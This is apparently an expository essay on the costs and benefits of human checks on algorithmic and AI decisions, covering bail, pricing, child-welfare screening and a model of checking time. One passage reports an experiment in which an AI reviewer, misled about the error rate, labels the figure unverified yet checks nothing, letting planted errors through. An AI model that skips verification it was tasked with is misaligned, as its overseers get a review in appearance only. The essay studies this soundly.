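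The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of facts it didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had committed a serious violent crime while on release. The two groups had similar experience and political affiliations, so a court could hardly have identified the better judges without tracking their results.

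A weak formula can still do worse than people. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the first randomised trial of a risk-assessment tool in court, covering 1,891 cases. The tool alone was less accurate than judges deciding without it, and it recommended cash bail unnecessarily often. Judges who saw its advice followed it about 70% of the time, but their error rates didn't change significantly. Removing the judges would probably have made those decisions worse.

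*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) reports that reoffending fell when parole officers in Georgia chose stricter supervision than an algorithm recommended. This doesn't show that the officers knew which parolees needed stricter supervision, because it may reduce reoffending no matter who receives it.

Pricing experiments suggest that companies benefit from being selective about which human overrides they allow. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets discounts and managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, first tested 32,000 products where they expected overrides to do badly. Blocking those overrides raised profits. In a second experiment, with about 650,000 products, blocking every override lowered revenue and had no significant effect on profits, because some overrides were good.

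*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) found that when managers at a car-parts retailer overrode the software, they reduced profits overall but did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing. One plausible reason is that the software had less sales history to learn from for newer products.

### A glitch at a child-welfare hotline

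The best field evidence for keeping a human check comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20. Some of the data behind the scores later turned out to be wrong, often because the system had returned a zero instead of the real value.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. This appears to have been good judgement, since more than half of the investigations into cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of other investigations.

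Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. The system marked the highest-risk cases, which staff had to investigate unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Staff investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of those the system had marked by mistake.

These results don't show that anyone noticed a wrong score. A worker who mostly ignored the score and relied on the call and the family's records would produce much the same pattern. Staff did use the scores somewhat, since their decisions matched the correct scores more closely after the tool arrived. But they had also learned the job without the tool and could still see the original data. A new employee who saw only the score would have had no way to correct it.

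### Counting the Bandages

The formula above treats a check as a single glance with a fixed cost, but a checker can look for ten seconds or ten minutes. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) asks how long they should spend. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once. This saved him 44 seconds, but he then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

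In Lijo's model, an AI's draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

An error costs R minutes to repair if the checker finds it and a larger number, C, if it gets through. Each extra minute of checking is less likely to find anything than the one before, so the checker should stop when the next minute is expected to save less than a minute. This gives the best checking time:

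V = κ × ln(q ÷ q₀), where q₀ = κ ÷ (C − R)

If q is below q₀, the checker shouldn't check at all. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600, so q₀ is about 0.85%. The model then gives these results:

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Drafts that still contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
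| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

A better AI doesn't reduce errors in the finished work until it is good enough to leave unchecked, because until then a sensible checker responds to the improvement by spending less time checking. This exact result depends on the assumed detection curve, and the model leaves out false alarms.

Trusting the AI too much loses more time than trusting it too little. With Lijo's numbers, a checker who underestimates the AI's error rate tenfold can lose up to 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the errors that get through, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses about 7 minutes.

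Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs with nine figures each. Its instructions set the time to look up a figure at 3 minutes and the penalty for missing an error at 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. This is the same condition as in the insurance example, but with perfect detection and no wrong overrides.

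The reviewer followed this arithmetic fairly closely. When told truthfully that 2% of drafts contained an error, it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews. At 5% it checked everything about half the time, and at 10% or higher it always checked everything.

The reviewer did much worse when Lijo misled it by saying the error rate was 3% when it was really 30%. It checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. By the time values in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

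This is a small test of one model with planted errors, so it provides little evidence about how people would behave. But a company that tells its checkers an AI is "99.9% accurate" should be sure the number applies to the work they are checking.

The number can also justify dropping a check. The model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so by the rule of three its error rate is probably below about 2.1%. That is under the 4.5% threshold, so the review could have been skipped. The insurance company's break-even rate is so low that it would have to audit about 10,800 claims without finding a single gross error to justify dropping its check.

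### Which cases should a person check?

Checking everything is only one option. The table compares five designs for 10,000 of the insurance claims, which contain 10 gross errors on average. Four of the designs need extra assumptions:

- **Random sample:** a person checks a tenth of the claims.
- **High stakes only:** a person checks the fifth of claims on which a gross error costs $46,000. On the rest, a gross error costs $1,000, so the average is still $10,000.
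- **Listed errors only:** the checker may veto only errors on a written list, which covers 70% of gross errors and reduces wrong overrides by 90%.
- **Automatic check first:** software costing 10 cents a claim flags 80% of gross errors and 100 right answers. A person looks only at the flagged claims.

| Design | Claims a person sees | Gross errors stopped | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 10,000 | 9.0 | $65,000 |
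| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.9 | $6,500 |
| High stakes only | 2,000 | 1.8 | $78,000 |
| Listed errors only | 10,000 | 6.3 | $43,000 |
| Automatic check first | 108 | 7.2 | $71,000 |

Checking only high-stakes claims does best here, although it stops fewer than two gross errors. But the stakes are hard to know in advance. A bicycle claim looks low-stakes, yet the AI could mistakenly pay out a million dollars on it, so the company should judge the stakes by the size of the payment as well as the type of claim.

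The list does worse than an open veto because the checker in this example rarely overrides a right answer. The list would do better if the checker overrode more than about 0.3% of right answers. Zalando's first experiment is a real example of restricting overrides, though it used predicted performance to choose which ones to block. A list also can't include errors that nobody has thought of, like the ring attack on KataGo before 2022.

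The automatic check beats checking everything only if it flags at least three-quarters of the gross errors. That may be easy for absurd payments, which a simple limit can catch. It is much harder for images, where the detector that Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates built removed only about 8% of the confusions between cats and dogs. If a person checks both the flagged claims and all the high-stakes ones, the gain rises to about $82,000.

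The table understates the value of random sampling because it counts only the errors that the checker stops directly. A sample can also reveal a new fault before it affects many more cases. Suppose the company handles 1,000 claims a day and a software update suddenly causes gross errors in 1% of them, which is ten errors a day at a total cost of $100,000. A person who checks 100 random claims a day has a 60% chance of catching at least one error on the first day and a 93% chance within three days. The sample costs about $250 a day, including wrong overrides, so it could be worth keeping even when checking every claim isn't.

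### The case for removing the person

The argument for full automation starts from the break-even rate. If an AI's gross errors become rare enough, a human check that once saved money will lose money, even if the checker is as careful as before. In the insurance example, this happens when the gross error rate falls to about a quarter of its initial level.

Evidence from hiring and bail suggests that people's confidence that a case is an exception is a poor guide to whether it is one. Most of the judges presumably thought they had good reasons to override the software. This weakens the argument for a human check on the grounds that people will always notice something the software misses.

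If a company can describe gross errors well enough to train a person to spot them, it can often write the same description into software, which won't miss errors out of boredom. If it can't describe them, it has little reason to assume that a checker will catch 90% of them. On this view, the money spent on checkers would do more good if spent on better automatic limits and testing.

This argument for automating a task is strong when errors are cheap or reversible and the AI has a long record on similar cases. It is weaker when one error could cost far more than any the company has seen, because the average loss is then hard to estimate.

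### Losses that haven't happened yet

Once the insurance AI's gross errors have become ten times rarer, the check costs $1.60 more per claim than it saves. But the AI might also have an undiscovered fault that adds several zeros to one payment in 100,000, at a cost of $10 million each time. If the fault exists and the person catches 90% of these payments, the check prevents an average loss of $90 per claim. The company should therefore keep the check if it thinks the fault has more than about a 2% chance of existing.

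Ordinary testing can't easily rule out such a fault. Even if it exists, there is a 90% chance that it won't appear in 10,000 test claims. A clean record also becomes less reassuring as conditions change. Recht notes that statistical rules can quickly become less accurate as the population changes, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades even though they stop working well within a few years.

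The reply has limits, because someone can imagine a disaster large enough to justify almost any check. The value of a check also depends on whether a person would catch the disaster. If the checker would notice only a tenth of these payments, the chance that the fault exists would have to be about 16%, rather than 2%, for the check to be worthwhile. A wrong veto can also cause a rare disaster.

A company can also limit some losses without having a person check every case. If the software can't pay more than $20,000 without separate approval, the $10 million error becomes impossible, and routine checks again cost more than they save. A human check is easier to justify when no such limit is available, as with a treatment that is routine for one patient but dangerous for another.
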